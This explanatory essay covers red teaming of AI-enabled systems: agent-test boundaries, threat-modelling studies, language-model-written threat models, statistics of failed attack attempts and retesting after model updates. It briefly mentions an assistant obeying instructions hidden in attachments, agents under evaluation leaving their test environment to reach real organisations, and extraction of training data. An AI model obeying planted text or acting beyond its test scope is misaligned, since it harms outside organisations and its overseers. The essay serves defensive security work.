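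| Defenders | Don't know about the test | Supply the systems and support the experiments |
| Duration | At least twelve weeks of active testing | Two exercises of nine months, four events in each |
| Physical steps | Possible | Central |
| Deception of people | Usual | Not among the listed techniques |
| Attacks that bypass the AI | Allowed | Excluded |

Neither programme tests everything at the office entrance. The company would probably do best to use a control team and leave its defenders unwarned, as the banks do, and to repeat experiments with different levels of access, as in SABER.

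### Tests of AI agents

A test of an AI agent needs its own threat model. The agent works in an environment built for the test, with imitation targets, accounts, a network and a scoring program. The agent, the environment and the staff who run the test form an AI-enabled system that can harm people not involved in the test.

The company can start by identifying possible losses, as in STPA-Sec. The agent might enter or damage an outsider's system, real personal data might end up in the test records, or the score might be wrong. None of these losses requires a malicious outsider, or even a malicious agent. An agent whose task is to break into a system may continue that task on a system outside the test.

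The next step is to write down what the test assumes about each boundary and who has to check it.

| Assumption | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| The agent can reach only the imitation targets | Whoever runs the network, from inside the test environment, before every series of runs |
| The agent's accounts work nowhere else | Whoever issues the accounts |
| Somebody will notice if the agent leaves the scope | The leader of the test, by staging a harmless breach |
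| That person can stop every copy of the agent | The same leader, with a practice stop |

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models under evaluation had reached real organisations after misconfigurations. The company running a test is responsible for the boundary between the test environment and outside computers, even if a supplier configures the environment, because the outside organisations have not agreed to the test and may not know it is taking place.

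These outsiders were in a worse position than Dallas County, which dealt with two people who could show a contract, answer questions and wait for the sheriff. An organisation that finds an agent in its systems sees only an intrusion and has to treat it as real.

Evaluators often switch off some of a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, which is another granted step. The boundary around the test then matters more, because the model is less likely to refuse a harmful action. A second barrier that doesn't depend on the same settings would help, so that one mistake can't remove both.

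The rules of engagement for an agent test should also specify what happens if the boundary fails. Somebody has to stop the runs, preserve the records and tell the affected organisation exactly what the agent did, so that it can repair the damage. That person needs the authority to do this immediately, without waiting for the company to assess the risk to its reputation.

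## What a whole-system test can show

A whole-system test takes longer and costs more than a test of the AI model alone. Before paying for one, a company should know what the wider test adds and what conclusions the result can support.

### Systems or models

If attackers take the easiest route, a team that attacks only the model, or only the software around it, imitates them badly. Sinha and colleagues therefore want AI red teaming to become a specialised branch of existing computer-security red teaming. Security teams would gain people who understand models, and AI teams would gain attacker profiles, rules of engagement, procedures for reporting flaws and well-maintained tools. Security teams have absorbed new technology before, including the internet and cloud services.

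Similarly, *AI Red Teaming*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency CISA, treats AI red teaming as a subset of testing and evaluation. It advises people who evaluate AI to avoid "reinventing the wheel", because software testers have over four decades of experience.

Sinha and colleagues support their argument with a review that several of them published in 2025. It compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams, which attack computer systems in general. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported agreeing terms with the host beforehand, scanning the target, analysing its weaknesses or exploiting its ordinary software. The cyber papers covered the stages of a test better, but none described a team exploiting an AI component.

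This shows only that two groups of authors write about different things, not that red teams work this way. Papers probably count as AI red teaming because they are about attacking a model, so it is unsurprising that all of them are. Researchers also get published for new attacks, not for describing a contract, and companies keep most test results secret. Microsoft's red team, for example, had found flaws in both models and ordinary software.

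A more direct test would give the same system to one mixed team and to two separate teams whose combined budget equals the mixed team's, then count the attack paths found under each arrangement. Sinha and colleagues cite no such trial, so their case rests mostly on reasoning about attackers.

### Harms without an intruder

According to Sinha and colleagues, some people who think AI differs in kind from ordinary software want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward programmes for finding them. They also fear that computer security would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*, an account of a panel discussion, likewise describes AI red teaming as fundamentally different from traditional security practice.

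I find their case most convincing for harms that can occur without an attacker. A chatbot can damage a lonely user's mental health. At the office entrance, the assistant might keep leaving visitors with unfamiliar names off the list. A team that measures success by whether it reached the server room would report neither. Digital Government Hub's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* summarises a report that recommends involving the public in red teaming and looking at social harms as well as technical ones.

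Sinha and colleagues reply that the two kinds of system have the same vulnerabilities, even if the systems themselves differ. They add that a system built from secure components can still be insecure, and that good controls can secure a system whose components are insecure. They would bring in specialists such as psychologists for tests that cover harms to users.

The claim about vulnerabilities seems too strong, since the same paper describes failures that are unique to AI and hard to explain. Sinha and colleagues make a stronger case about flaws that nobody can repair. Computer security already has some, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors.

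The argument that attackers take the easiest path also applies only where there is an adversary, so it is no reason for a company to have physical intrusion testers study whether a chatbot upsets people. The company could avoid much of the dispute by starting from the losses it wants to prevent, as STPA-Sec does. It could assign a mixed red team to the losses an attacker might cause, and study the rest in trials with ordinary users.

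Some of the disagreement is about what "red teaming" means. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls the definition "fuzzier" in AI than in cybersecurity. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) also found it unclear what the term means and what role the practice can play in regulation.

### A wider idea of red teaming

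Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to question a project before anyone builds it. They divide the work into three levels. Micro-level red teaming tests the model. Macro-level red teaming covers the whole system across seven stages: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Meta-level red teaming coordinates the other two and looks for risks that arise when models, people and organisations interact.

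For the meta level they make six recommendations:

- analyse interactions between components as well as the components
- combine red teaming with ordinary testing
- share reports of flaws between organisations
- pass findings between the model and system levels in both directions
- include emergent behaviour in threat models
- watch for changes in behaviour over time

At the office, the first stage would be to ask whether reception needs an AI assistant at all. The two-way exchange is also useful. If a model test shows that the assistant obeys text hidden in attachments, the company should check what else opens attachments. If the building manager decides to let visitors' badges open the stairs, the people testing the assistant should know that a false booking is now more useful to an attacker.

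The proposal is more useful as an agenda than as a method. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that organisations begin by mapping their present tests onto the three levels. A company could do this in an afternoon, and might well find that nobody tests the whole system. But the researchers don't work through a case or say which questions matter most when money is short. Their advice on emergent behaviour is especially hard to apply, because they don't explain how a team would find such behaviour.

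Majumdar and colleagues also doubt whether security practices will transfer to AI systems, which behave probabilistically and depend heavily on their social setting. Their doubt deserves some weight because they, like Sinha and colleagues, want to learn from cybersecurity. Experiments could show whether the practices transfer.

### How complete threat models are

A red team usually tests attack paths that are already written down, so it tends to miss those the threat model omits. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how large such omissions can be in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. Over three years, 57 master's students in computer science applied STRIDE to a system for publishing digital newspapers. Experts decided which threats in the method's standard catalogue applied, then marked the students' reports.

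| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41, in 10 teams | 16, in 4 teams |
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Share of applicable threats overlooked | 64% | 69% |

The third-year system already had some security controls, and the students drew much larger diagrams of it. Including the time spent writing up the threats halves the rate of 1.8 an hour.

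In the first two years, the best team found 53 threats and missed 2, while the worst found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer didn't find more. The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and apparently didn't realise how much they had missed.

The true gaps are probably larger, because a threat could count as overlooked only if it was in the catalogue. At the office entrance, for example, forgetting the loading bay would not have counted. On the other hand, the participants were students working on one system, and professionals may do better.

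A second team could find threats that the first one missed. If each team independently found 36 per cent of the threats, two would together find about 59 per cent and three about 74 per cent. In practice, teams that use the same catalogue miss many of the same threats, so it would be better to give the second team a different method.

An incomplete threat model can still be useful. In the third year, the four teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, all four neglected how the system would verify users' identities, although the task explicitly asked for this. Afterwards, they covered passwords, secure transmission and suspicious logins. Threat counts can also hide differences in importance. *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues) compared two approaches in industrial case studies. Both produced the same number of threats in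 a given time, but participants using a STRIDE variant called eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones.

Newer threat-modelling techniques may still miss threats to the system around an AI model. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) applied three techniques to systems that use generative AI and found that they best covered threats to the model's inputs, such as prompt injection and poisoning.

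### Threat models written by language models

A language model can produce a threat model in minutes. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) measured what such threat models miss, using two applications deliberately built with 70 flaws in total. They compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5, with Microsoft's conventional threat-modelling tool. They gave neither tool the list of flaws.

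ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws (93 per cent), and Microsoft's tool covered 39 (56 per cent). ThreMoLIA found all ten flaws in an AI customer-support feature, and Microsoft's tool found none of them.

The comparison makes ThreMoLIA look somewhat better than it is. For one application, the 65 combines the results of two configurations that received extra documentation. With only the diagram and its description, the tool covered 53 of the 70, or 76 per cent, which is still clearly better. Adamov and colleagues also didn't count false alarms, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would have scored 100 per cent. GPT-5's training data may have included both applications, although the researchers renamed them to reduce this risk.

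Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*. They compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human novices and experts on two systems that, like the office gate, use biometric authentication. The tools performed poorly compared with the people, particularly on expert-level threats. The researchers used software to match the tools' threats with those the people had identified, so they may have missed some that the tools had worded differently.

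These results don't necessarily conflict, because Adamov and colleagues asked whether a tool covers known software flaws, many of them common, while Mollaeefar and colleagues asked whether it finds what experts find. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* falls between the two. It tested three language models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found plausible threats, including some not on the list, but lacked an expert's depth and reliability.

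Models also make mistakes in the simpler task of sorting threats into STRIDE's six types. The most accurate of the five models in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) scored 72 per cent. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models and found that larger models usually did better, but not consistently or by enough to make them reliable. Newer models may have improved on all these figures.

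Checking a language model's threat model is harder than producing it. On the blog Shostack + Friends, Adam Shostack criticises one by a recent model as "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert". Using another language model as the judge only partly helps. *ThreatForest* (2026), which describes a generator of attack trees, uses such judges and warns that they can share the generator's blind spots. It also doesn't measure how often the generator invents threats. It is sensible for people to list threats themselves before asking the model what is missing. The model may then suggest threats they overlooked, and they can reject its bad suggestions.

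### What thirty failures mean

Suppose testers send the booking assistant 30 messages and none of them gets a false booking. If every message has the same independent chance p of working, the probability of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰. This is less than 5 per cent if p is above 9.5 per cent, so the test gives a 95 per cent upper bound of roughly 10 per cent on the success rate. For n failures and no successes, the bound is approximately 3/n unless n is very small.

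A low success rate per try can still be dangerous. If each message has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 messages has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, by the earlier formula for repeated messages.

| Test attempts, all failures | Upper bound per try | Chance of success in 100 tries at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
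| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The first row applies to most combinations in the traffic-sign study, which ran each one three times. The true success rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show that. If no attack succeeded in testing and an attacker gets as many tries as the testers had, the result is still compatible with a 95 per cent chance that at least one of those tries succeeds.

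Testers would need about 5,800 failed attempts in a row to be confident that an attacker with 100 tries has less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. Software can send that many messages to an assistant, but no team can try that many stories on a guard. For human steps, the company has to rely more on procedures that would work even if the guard believed the story.

The bound also applies only to attempts like the ones the testers made. Testing thirty wordings of one trick gives little evidence about a different trick, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better with later attempts. Testers should therefore report how many different ideas they tried as well as how many messages they sent.

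A single success leaves wide uncertainty too. If one of 30 messages works, the estimated rate is 3.3 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 17 per cent.

### Steps and whole paths

Testing each step of an attack path separately and multiplying the success rates may give a badly wrong answer. Suppose that at nine in the morning, when the lobby is crowded, the guard admits 90 per cent of false visitors, and 90 per cent of those admitted follow an employee into the server room. At quieter times both figures are 10 per cent. A team that splits its tests equally between busy and quiet times will measure 50 per cent for each step and calculate 25 per cent for the path. If it tested the whole path with the same split, it would measure 41 per cent.

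An attacker who picks a time at random in the same way would actually succeed on 41 per cent of attempts, because the two steps tend to be easy at the same times. The average for each step was correct, but an attacker can choose when to come, and one who always comes at nine would succeed on 81 per cent of attempts.

Separate tests can also make a path look easier than it is. A tester who starts upstairs with a badge is calm and has the whole day. A real intruder may be delayed by the guard and arrive after everyone has gone home and the doors are locked. The hospital researchers tested access to scans and the effect of altered scans separately, so their results don't give a success rate for the complete attack.

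Few attempts in a whole-path test reach the later steps, so the test yields little data on them. A reasonable plan is to measure each step separately and then run the complete path several times, at the hour an attacker would choose. If the complete runs succeed much more or less often than expected from the separate measurements, the team has probably missed a connection between the steps.

### Three different claims

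Readers of a test report can easily turn one claim into another.

| Claim | Example | What a test can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| A path exists | A stranger can reach the server room with a false booking | One complete success proves it for the system as it was that day |
| A path is likely to work | About one false booking in five leads to the server room | Repeated attempts give a range |
| No path exists | No stranger can reach the server room | Failed attempts can never establish this |

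If the company lets testers skip a step, such as getting a badge, their success doesn't prove that an attacker could complete that step, or therefore the whole path. The drone wargame produced plausible paths but didn't prove that any would work, because nobody flew a drone.

For the second claim, a test can estimate how often an attempt works, but not how often anyone will make one. A path with a 20 per cent success rate that someone tries once in ten years is a smaller risk than a path with a 1 per cent rate that someone tries every day. To estimate how often attempts will happen, the company needs evidence about real attackers, such as its own incident records.

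A test can't show that no attack path exists, because the team can't try every path, including those it hasn't thought of. A design can rule out a particular path more convincingly than any number of failed attacks. If the server room has no connection to the booking assistant's network, nobody needs to send the assistant 5,800 messages to find out whether they can make it open one. But somebody still has to check that the connection really is missing, and its absence doesn't stop an attacker from getting in through the door.

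A good report would give the team's results and the gaps in its testing rather than call the system "secure". For example, it could say that the team reached the server room in two of nine attempts, that it sent 400 messages based on 12 ideas without getting a false booking, and that nobody tested the loading bay.

### After a model update

The results start to go out of date as soon as the test ends. A new guard or a rearranged lobby can make them less accurate, but the company will probably notice those changes. It might not notice if the supplier of the booking assistant replaces its model overnight without telling anyone. Majumdar and colleagues recommend continued monitoring for this reason, and point out that an unchanged model can also perform worse when the world around it changes.

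Tests of software are much easier to repeat than tests of people. The team can save every message it sent and send them all again after an update. Since a model's answers can vary, the team has to send each message more than once. A message that works 20 per cent of the time has an 80 per cent chance of failing on a single retry, but only about an 11 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row.

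Small changes are harder to detect. To have a good chance of noticing that an update has doubled the success rate from 2 to 4 per cent, the team would need more than a thousand independent messages for each version. If every old attack fails when the test is rerun, new attacks may still work, because the supplier may have trained the new model on the old messages. The team should therefore write some new ones each time.

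The company can retest less by relying on controls outside the model. A model update doesn't change the rule that a host must confirm each booking, so a short check that the rule still works may be enough until the next full test.

### Cost and repairs

Few prices are published. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* gives a range from 25,000 dollars for basic automated testing to 200,000 for a "full stack" assessment. Forrester is a research company that sells advice on choosing such tests. The Iowa courthouse contract, at 75,000 dollars, falls within that range but was for a different kind of work.

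Since automated messages are cheap and visits by skilled testers are expensive, a company with a small budget could send thousands of messages and pay for only a few visits. It should use those visits where the result could change a decision. If it has already decided to replace the lock on the loading bay, paying a tester to get past the old one would be a waste.

It should also set aside money for repairs. Majumdar and colleagues warn that without a process for tracking, fixing and rechecking problems, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". Neither they nor Sinha and colleagues report how many findings organisations fix, a figure that would be more informative than the number of findings.

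A flaw fixed in one company's models may still appear in another's. Sinha and colleagues describe a flaw that let outsiders extract a model's training data. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Majumdar and colleagues repeat a proposal for a centre that would send reports to organisations according to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive those about its Llama 3.3 model. If reports were tagged only by model, Google wouldn't have received the one about OpenAI's, so the centre would also need tags for types of flaw. This fits Sinha and colleagues' advice to treat unrepairable AI weaknesses as classes.

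Inside a company, each finding needs a deadline, a retest date and an owner with the authority and money to fix it. Assigning an owner is hardest when a finding crosses departments. If the false booking passes through the assistant and the guard, IT and security may each expect the other to deal with it. Somebody above both departments has to decide who will pay for the host-confirmation rule.
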